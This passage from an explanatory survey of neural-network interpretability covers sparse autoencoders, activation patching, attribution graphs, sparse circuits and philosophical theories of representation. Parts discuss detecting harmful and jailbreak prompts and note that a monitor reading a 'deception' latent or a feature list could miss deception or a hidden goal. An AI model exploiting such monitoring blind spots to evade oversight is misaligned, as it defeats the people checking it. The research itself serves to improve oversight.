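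In Gemma, the latent for "short" fired about five times as strongly as the main S latent but contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that direction from the latent left it with no significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Someone monitoring a "deception" latent could therefore miss cases of deception for no visible reason.

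### A practical test at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They trained detectors on some requests and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected detectors built from a few meaningful latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than ordinary linear probes, which might pick up accidental patterns.

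On the unfamiliar set, the linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one over 99.9% of the time. No single latent could fit the training data, and detectors with about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on states rebuilt by the SAE, instead of the real ones, ranked pairs correctly 0.2 percentage points less often for familiar prompts and 4.8 points less often for unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had lost relevant information.

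Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs. They also point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. A probe can still detect harmful intent by combining many features, even if none of them means "harmful". But the lack of a single concept wouldn't explain why information is missing from the rebuilt states.

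### Do the labels survive a paraphrase?

If labels describe what a model represents, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave most of them in place. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five small open models. They chose a word with several senses in each sentence, reworded the text before it, and recorded the hidden states at that word. Then they compared the 20 most active latents before and after the rewording, dividing the number of latents in both lists by the number in at least one. If two lists share 10 latents, for example, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

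The table gives the average overlap across layers, with the worst layer in brackets.

| Model and stand-in | One synonym | All content words replaced by synonyms | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
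| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

The worst result in the table came from one layer of GPT-2's SAE, where the lists shared only eight or nine of 20 latents after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about two after a full rewording. The drops of 73% and 95% in the paper's summary match only this row.

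These figures also come from points chosen by a search, rather than from the paraphrases themselves. Ladner and Althoff drew a box around the recorded states, spanning the lowest to the highest value of each number, and searched inside it for the point that changed the list most. GPT-2's states have 768 numbers, so a box around two states can have 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, only two of which belong to real sentences. In one example, they changed "someone" to "somebody" in a question about how to culture a sample, and at the point their search found, all four biology-related labels had disappeared from the top eight. The synonym alone may have had a much smaller effect.

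They also measured the gap between the SAE or transcoder and its target, defined as the largest error in any single number anywhere in the box. A search gives a lower bound on this gap, and a formal verifier gives an upper bound that holds for every point in the box. Both bounds grew in later layers. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the SAE's gap was below 1, about as large as the changes that such inputs caused in the model's own states. Ladner and Althoff judge the later layers too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. Larger activations in those layers could explain part of the growth, because the gap is not measured relative to the size of the state. GPT-2's transcoders generally had larger gaps than its SAEs, as expected, because they have to imitate a computation instead of copying a state.

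Some changes in the labels may be correct, because the models themselves are sensitive to wording. GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

Retraining can shrink the certified gap, but it did much less to keep the labels stable. When Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 SAE in layer 6 to keep its error small throughout the box, the certified gap fell by about 90%, and the average number of active latents fell from 74 to 14. However, only two or three of the top 20 latents were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 at every point in the box. The retrained SAE also reconstructed the original sentences slightly less well. But in a separate experiment with a much smaller box, where each number could vary by only 0.01 either way, retraining raised the median certified gap from 11 to 30.

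### Uses that survive, and attempts at repair

SAEs are still useful for suggesting things to check by other means. While preparing their harmful-request experiment, Smith and colleagues found that a latent for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have told the sets apart by punctuation. They corrected the data before training the linear probe, so the SAE contributed to the probe's success. Mislabeling the latent would have done little harm, because anyone can search the prompts for question marks. Smith and colleagues note that simpler methods can also find such flaws, but they still expect SAEs to help audit models and investigate puzzling failures.

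Newer designs are meant to fix particular faults. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the first latents have to rebuild the state on their own. If a general latent such as "starts with S" leaves gaps for more specific latents to fill, the small dictionaries rebuild the state less accurately, so training discourages such gaps. Smith and colleagues report substantial progress against absorption, but Matryoshka was one of the three types that recovered only 7 to 9% of the invented features. *Tree SAE* (2026) is designed to learn the hierarchy of general and specific features explicitly.

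Smith and colleagues also addressed latents that fire on a large share of tokens and often have no clear meaning. A penalty on the number of active latents is the same whether two latents each fire on 25% of tokens or one fires on 50% and the other never does. If we add the squares of the frequencies instead, the totals are 0.125 and 0.25, so the second arrangement receives the larger penalty. A penalty that includes these squares largely removed the overactive latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

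*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that it is reasonable to keep working on better SAEs, but that this is different from believing the current ones are great. Accuracy alone wouldn't be enough for a safety audit. Ladner and Althoff warn that even a faithful stand-in may have no latent for an unsafe feature, so an auditor who reads only the labels would see no sign of it.

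## How is a representation traced from the input to the output?

Latent labels, lens readouts, and probe predictions each describe a state at one point in the network. Another strategy is to infer a state's meaning from what produces it and what it causes. Suppose a state appears whenever a prompt mentions a city in Texas, and replacing it makes the model answer as if the city were in California. It is then reasonable to think the state represents Texas and the model uses it that way. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, compares this strategy to explanation in biology and neuroscience, where researchers break a system into parts, find out what each part does, and sometimes rebuild the whole as a model. Applying this strategy to a neural network means finding a circuit.

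### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, researchers replace a component's activation, usually with zero or with its average over many inputs, to see how the output changes. Setting it to zero can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Take a unit in the digit network with an activation of 0.9 and an outgoing weight of w. Setting the activation to zero lowers the total that reaches the next unit by 0.9w. If we flip the unit in the way that leaves every output unchanged, its activation becomes 0.1, and setting it to zero raises the total by 0.1w. Setting the unit to its average has the same effect in both networks.

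Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a different input. Let the clean prompt ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and let the corrupted prompt name Oakland instead. We measure the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". If this difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and copying one state from the clean run into the corrupted run raises it to 3, then

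(3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5

so the patched state restores 80% of the effect.

Such percentages don't have to add up to 100. Suppose the output is u₁ + u₂ but can't exceed 1, and both units are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either unit restores 100% of the effect, but setting either one to zero on the clean prompt changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. A researcher who used only ablation might conclude that neither unit affects the output.

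Cirillo and colleagues tried patching on their sound classifier. They took the output of the first MLP block for a vacuum cleaner and inserted it while the network was processing the sound of rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the second or third block also worked. The early MLP blocks must therefore carry information that separates the two sounds, but the experiment doesn't show which property of the sounds those blocks represent.

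Each patch requires another run of the network. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all possible patches from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h′ − h)

where M is the measured output, h the current state and h′ its replacement. This has the same weakness as gradients on pixels: where the output is locally flat, the estimate is zero, even if the full replacement would change the output.

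### A network that adds on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of tracing a whole computation. It studies a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 50 + 70 is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. The researchers trained the transformer, which had 512 MLP neurons, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Each number was a separate token, so the input didn't show which numbers were next to each other.

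The trained network places each number a on several circles, at the points

(cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa)), where wₖ = 2πk/113

For frequency k, adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of the way around the circle. This network relies on five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add the angles for a and b, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

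sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

The attention heads and the MLP neurons do the multiplying. The score for each possible answer c is then roughly a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

Each output unit has its own fixed c, so cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are constants that the network can store as weights.

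We can check this for 50 + 70. If c = 7, then a + b − c = 113, so the angle is 2πk, a whole number of turns, and all five cosines are 1. If the cosines count equally, the score is 5. For c = 8, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2.

A single frequency would barely separate some answers. At k = 14, eight steps go almost exactly once around the circle, so the wrong answer 15, eight steps from the right one, gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five frequencies, 15 scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

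### How they tested it

The weights provided the first evidence. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies, and a random list would need all of them. The network's embedding table has substantial waves at only six frequencies, five of which matter later in the network. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activations along the ten matching directions, the predicted functions of a + b explained 93 to 98% of the variance.

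They then replaced parts of the network with what the algorithm predicted. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation, so they replaced each of those neurons with the formula.

| Change to the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Formulas in place of 433 neurons | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP activations reduced to the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
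| The ten directions removed from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. It does better than the original network when only those directions are kept. The algorithm therefore isn't an exact description of the network, which also contains some activity that slightly interferes with the right answer.

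Knowing the algorithm also helped explain a pattern in training known as grokking. The network got all its training pairs right early on but failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network using only the five frequencies, or everything except them, and found that the algorithm had developed gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400. The sudden improvement came afterwards, while training was removing the memorized answers.

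In this network, researchers can say what a hidden state represents, where the network represents it, and how the network computes and uses it. A pair of directions in the MLP layer represents the sum a + b as an angle. Looking for units that stand for particular numbers would not have revealed this.

### Same task, different algorithm

Similar networks can learn to do the sum another way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions models without attention whose algorithms don't use the trigonometric identities.

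One alternative, nicknamed the "pizza", averages the points for a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. If the points are at 40 and 100 degrees, their midpoint lies in the direction of 70 degrees, and doubling that gives the sum, 140. The midpoint moves towards the centre as the points move apart, and when they are directly opposite each other it has no direction. The output of such a network should therefore be less confident for some sums than for others, depending on a − b. Both kinds of network put the numbers on circles, so finding the circles isn't enough to tell which algorithm a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes a more abstract description that would cover the different mechanisms.

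Researchers can also miss a simple algorithm by looking for the wrong pattern, as happened with Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours". Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to need nearly every frequency, which made their method look much less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they use only a few frequencies when we arrange the numbers by their discrete logarithms. A number's discrete logarithm is the power to which we must raise a chosen base to get that number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their exponents, so the network can use the same method as for addition.

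### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces part of a language model's computation for one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start building one by training a transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each latent in their transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with such a transcoder and tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but without high confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same in about 50% of cases.

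For a particular prompt, they close the gap by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values in the original run. The outputs now match exactly, but only because of the corrections. Fixing these values makes the direct effects between latents linear. The contribution of latent s to latent t is

A = aₛ × w

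where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the total strength of the direct paths between them. If a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a "Texas" latent, for example, it contributes 1.2 to that latent's input. The graph shows these contributions as arrows. The researchers remove the parts with little influence on the output, then group latents with related meanings by hand.

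Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a transcoder of 30 million latents. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin", the main paths were:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

There were also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorized shortcut.

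The graph describes the transcoder, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing "say a capital" led to answers that weren't capitals. This suggests that the model combines the state with the request for a capital, and that activating "California" doesn't simply make words related to California more likely whatever the question. The researchers had chosen their labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

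The labels are still rough. For example, one of the latents in the "Texas" group fires on text about law and government in Texas. Only the "Texas" part matters for this prompt, although law and government may matter for other prompts.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even these examples cover only a small part of what the model does.

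The graphs' most serious omission is attention. They show what information moves between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the step in which the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as correct, but not how it knew that 1945 was right.

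The corrections for the transcoder's mistakes are also unexplained. In a request for malware disguised with misspellings and odd capitals, corrections accounted for nearly everything at the disguised words, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. By default, graphs show only active latents. Claude has "can't answer" latents that are on unless a familiar name or question suppresses them, so it may make up an answer because one of these latents is off, and the graph would not show it by default.

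Even a correct graph may describe a mechanism that differs from the model's own. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected transcoder version, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The transcoder version therefore predicts nearby effects more reliably than distant ones.

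Researchers know much less about a large model than about the modular network, as ordinary addition shows. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the latents for a final 9 should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

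Other researchers have extended the method since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available for open models. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through neurons, without a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a model that processes both pictures and text, but human experts still work out the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate some of the grouping and labelling. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, still holds the attention fixed for each prompt.

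### Training networks to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make tracing easier by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow.

Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activations. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged performance on the task.

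In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The researchers interpreted these parts from their role in this task. Only some of the parts they examined kept a single meaning across the rest of the training data.

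Researchers used a second circuit to predict behaviour they hadn't yet seen. To choose between closing one list bracket and closing two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should wrongly close just one bracket when a nested list gets long. The full model did make this mistake, even with the parts outside the circuit left in place, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's success on the original task, because the researchers had to understand the mechanism to know which examples would break it.

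Sparser weights make circuits smaller, but they also make a model of a given size less capable. A larger model can compensate, though Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than equally capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### The results of 2026

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether they could understand single weights without choosing a task first. They removed a weight, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage on new text, while restoring the weight everywhere else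 undid no more than 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues had a rule that passed reliably, as did 10% in another sparse model. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack such a rule.

Other researchers dispute whether the small circuits show how the models work. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori replicated the main results but also found evidence that the circuits don't match the models' computations. The search accepts any small set of parts that can do the task when everything else is held fixed, but the full model might do the task differently. The bracket experiment is less open to this objection because it tested the full model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), which studies models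 at five levels of sparsity, adds that conclusions about circuits depend on the methods used to find and compare them.

Limiting activations instead of weights can also produce small circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. In 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the model's chosen word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. However, the sparse model had to be larger, since a dense model with MLP blocks an eighth as wide reached the same loss.

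Their model can also be used to test transcoders, because the true parts of each MLP block are known. They trained a transcoder with the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once. The latent closest to each neuron's output direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to it, compared with 0.47 for an SAE. Transcoders were clearly better, but even under these favourable conditions many of their directions did not closely match the true ones.

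None of this explains a dense model that already exists. Removing weights after training doesn't seem to help. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruned versions of a vision transformer had slightly larger circuits than the original. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect.

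Further training can also make only the attention of an existing model sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and compared the attention heads that mattered most on two tasks before and after the training. Only about 40 to 50% were the same, so much of what researchers learn from the sparser model may not apply to the original.

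## What would make an interpretation of a hidden state true?

Patching and circuit tracing show what produces a hidden state and how the state affects the output, but they don't explain why those facts would make the state represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly with brains in mind. *Use and usability* (2026) compares how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science use the word "representation", without trying to settle on a single definition.

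Othello-GPT, the model that learned Othello from lists of moves, is a good test case. Let R be the model's state along the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for the corner square A1. What would make it true that R represents who owns the disc on A1?

### Is it enough for R to carry information?

On informational theories, R represents the owner because it carries information about the owner. We can measure this as the mutual information

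I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is our uncertainty about the owner z and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R. Suppose each player owns the disc on half of the boards, and R is right 99% of the time for both. Then H(z) is 1 bit, H(z | R) is about 0.08 bits, and R carries 0.92 bits.

But almost anything can carry information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

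Mistakes are harder to explain by correlation alone. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem" with a brain state that dogs normally trigger, but that a horse triggers in poor light. Either the state represents dogs and is wrong about the horse, or it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is right both times. The correlations fit both readings, but they fit the second better because it has no exceptions. Similarly, R correlates perfectly with "the disc on A1 is mine, or this is one of the boards that fool the model", so if the best correlation fixed the content, R could never be wrong. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream theories require a representation to meet: it carries information, it influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can misrepresent.

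*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the hidden states of the language model LLaMA. The probes were 72 to 97% accurate, but they did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, sometimes worse than chance. They were probably detecting something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

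### Can training give R a function?

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed teleological theories, which hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In animals, that function comes from evolution or learning. A state can then be wrong in the way a broken thermometer is, by failing to perform its function.

Training could give a network's states functions too. Poldrack (2020) applies this idea in *The physics of representation* to an image classifier that calls a panda a gibbon after someone has altered the picture in ways people can't see. In theory, the network's "gibbon" response might represent "gibbons, or pictures altered like this one". Poldrack rejects that reading because we know the network was trained to minimize errors in classifying objects, and by that standard its answer is a mistake.

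This works well for an output unit, which had a target in training, but R had no target. Training preserved R because it helped the model predict the next move, and more than one description of its function fits that fact. R might track whether the player about to move owns the disc on A1, or whether that disc could close off a trapped line for that player. Under the rules of Othello, these are always both true or both false, so training could never have favoured one over the other. Neuroscientists often vary the stimulus to resolve this kind of uncertainty. Poldrack notes that if a picture on a computer screen activates the visual cortex, the region could be detecting screens, scenes or edges, and simpler stimuli help to separate these. No board can separate the two readings of R, but perhaps that doesn't matter, since both lead to the same predictions about the model's moves.

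Another objection is that historical theories seem to give history too much weight. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact copy of a person, "Swampman". On a strictly historical theory, Swampman's brain states represent nothing. The equivalent for Othello-GPT would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match the trained model's exactly. It would predict the same moves and respond to the same edits, but its R would have no function. Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's reply, which is that Swampman starts without settled contents and acquires them by learning from success and failure. A network like this would not acquire any if its weights never changed again. This difference between the two networks doesn't matter for predicting what they do.

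### Does the rest of the network decide what R represents?

According to role theories, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. On this view, R represents ownership because the later layers use it as ownership, so editing it changes the predicted moves to match. Role theories also allow for misrepresentation, because after an edit the later layers treat the disc as the player's own even though the moves so far have given it to the opponent.

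One objection is that even complete knowledge of a state's role can leave several interpretations open. In the network that adds numbers modulo 113, every correct sum stays correct if we double every number: 50 + 70 = 7 becomes 100 + 27 = 14. The same holds for multiplying by any number from 1 to 112, so the network is a perfect adder under 112 different readings of its states. Only the dictionary that the network's designers wrote to assign tokens to numbers determines which reading is the intended one.

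Another objection is that a state's role may depend on the whole network. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) points out that when every unit helps to represent everything, changing one weight changes the contribution of all the others. If a state's content depended on its entire role, the content would change at every training step, and no two networks would share any contents. Proponents of a role theory therefore have to specify which parts of a state's role determine its content.

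### Can relations among states fix their contents?

According to structural theories, relations among hidden states represent relations among things in the world because the two share a pattern, as distances on a map match distances between towns. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of place cells in rats, each of which is active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and according to several models of navigation, the brain uses this pattern to find short routes.

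Structural theories are attractive for language models because these models learn mostly from text. Bender and Koller (2020) compared such a model to an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to imitate their messages. The octopus could write convincingly about coconuts without ever having come across one. Structural theories might explain how a model could still learn to represent the world from text alone. In the language model BERT, for instance, the similarities among the states for words like "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" modestly match the similarities among the colours themselves.

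However, matching patterns are easy to construct, an objection that Williams traces back to at least 1928. We can pair any 64 hidden states with the 64 squares of an Othello board and define two states as "neighbours" whenever their squares touch, which guarantees a perfect match. Most structural theorists therefore also require that the system use the correspondence and that this use explain its success. Williams adds that a match with one thing can be a by-product of a match with another. For example, BERT's states might match colours only because they match the way people use colour words.

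Yetman describes an experiment in which a language model did seem to use such relations. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the colour range, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs. They then rotated the colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the relations among the colours the same. The model scored 36%. It seems to have used the pattern of relations, but that pattern fits the rotated names as well as the real ones.

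R has a similar problem. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees, or reflecting it in either diagonal, leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged. In a complete collection of legal games, A1 and H8 therefore have the same role, and relations among the states can't settle which of the two corners R is about. The names of the moves in the input can settle it, and uneven training data could too, as in the version of the model trained without games that open with C5. The other three opening moves are rotations or reflections of C5, so leaving out only the C5 games removes the symmetry.

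### Do the parts of a network represent anything?

Duede argues that we have no general reason to assign meanings to hidden units or layers. He grants that networks represent things in what he calls the functional sense, which only requires a state to have identifiable effects on behaviour. He asks whether the parts of a network also correspond to parts of the system it models. In a linear regression, nearly every variable stands for something that someone measured. Highly idealised models such as lattice gas automata are at the other extreme. They reproduce the large-scale flow of a fluid, although the lattice corresponds to nothing in a real fluid. Duede puts deep networks near this extreme. Their inputs and outputs have meanings, and the network as a whole represents its target, but he thinks this doesn't justify interpreting the hidden units and layers.

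One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the formation energy of materials. Its developers concluded that the early layers represent single elements and the later ones represent interactions between elements. Duede replies that each layer does compute a function of the previous one, but composing functions is different from composing concepts. To interpret the layers this way, the developers had to assume in the first place that the layers represented chemical facts.

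Yetman argues that some hidden states do represent things, and offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state R of a system to represent a feature z:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: the system can use that information. A map of Toronto is exploitable if I can navigate by it, but not if I can only soak up milk with it.
- Behaviour: using the information enables behaviour related to z that holds up under small changes in circumstances.
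- Role: R is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

Othello-GPT's board states meet all four. A simple linear probe can read them, which is good evidence that the information is there and that later layers can use it. The edits show that the board states help cause the model's moves.

Unlike Millière and Buckner, Yetman doesn't require that a state be able to misrepresent. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will still get a driver across the city, so a representation can be largely inaccurate and still lead to success. Yetman also leaves open what determines a representation's content. The four conditions can establish that R is a representation, but not whether it represents a disc on a board or a property of a list of moves.

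Poldrack argues more broadly that networks must have representations. There are too many possible photographs of about 1.5 million pixels for any system to store an answer for each, so a successful classifier has to exploit the structure of the world. But the network as a whole could do this without any single unit or direction standing for an object or a property, and Duede's doubts are about these individual units and directions.

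Duede and Yetman are partly arguing about different claims, since Duede rejects a general assumption and Yetman defends particular cases. The modular addition network, in which simple formulas could replace most of the neurons, is a clear exception to Duede's picture. By Duede's own standard, it is a detailed model of its target. But researchers had to show this for that network, and their result doesn't justify assuming the same about others.

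### Variables that make sense only inside a program

Suppose a program multiplies 5 by 7 by adding 5 to a total seven times, stopping when a counter reaches 7. When the counter is at 3, it means that the program has done three additions. That 3 isn't a property of 5, 7 or 35, and it makes sense only to someone who knows how the program works. Nearly every multiplication brings the counter to 3 at some point, so collecting the inputs that do this wouldn't reveal what the 3 means. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses a loop counter to argue against assuming that every internal variable has a meaning we can state in terms of inputs and outputs.

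The essay accepts the weak claim that networks represent many features as directions. It doubts the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way. It also doubts that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. In small Pythia language models, for example, several sparse autoencoder latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but on the texts that activated them most, many of these latents seemed to have a narrower role. The essay concludes that a latent's meaning is its use, which can change from one circuit to another.

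Some knowledge, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit, may have no state of its own. The chess program AlphaZero might choose one move over another because a search through many positions gave it a better average result, without storing the reasons anywhere. A system could likewise pursue a goal without storing it anywhere. Listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger could then miss the goal, even if the list were complete.

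### Identifying digits from weights alone

If relations among units fix what the units represent, we should be able to identify a unit from those relations. Lässig (2025) tested this in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, using networks with the same layout as the digit network described earlier. He tried to identify the output units because their correct meanings were already known.

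Each output unit has 50 incoming weights. For every pair of output units, Lässig computed the cosine similarity of their weights:

cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change these similarities, so we can compare them across networks. Lässig made a reference table by averaging the tables from five networks whose output order was known. For each new network, whose outputs were shuffled, Lässig searched all 3,628,800 possible orders for the one that best matched the reference. In a second method, Lässig trained a transformer on 800 networks to name a digit from the table of similarities.

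| Training of the digit networks | Matching to the reference | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| With dropout | 100% | 75% |

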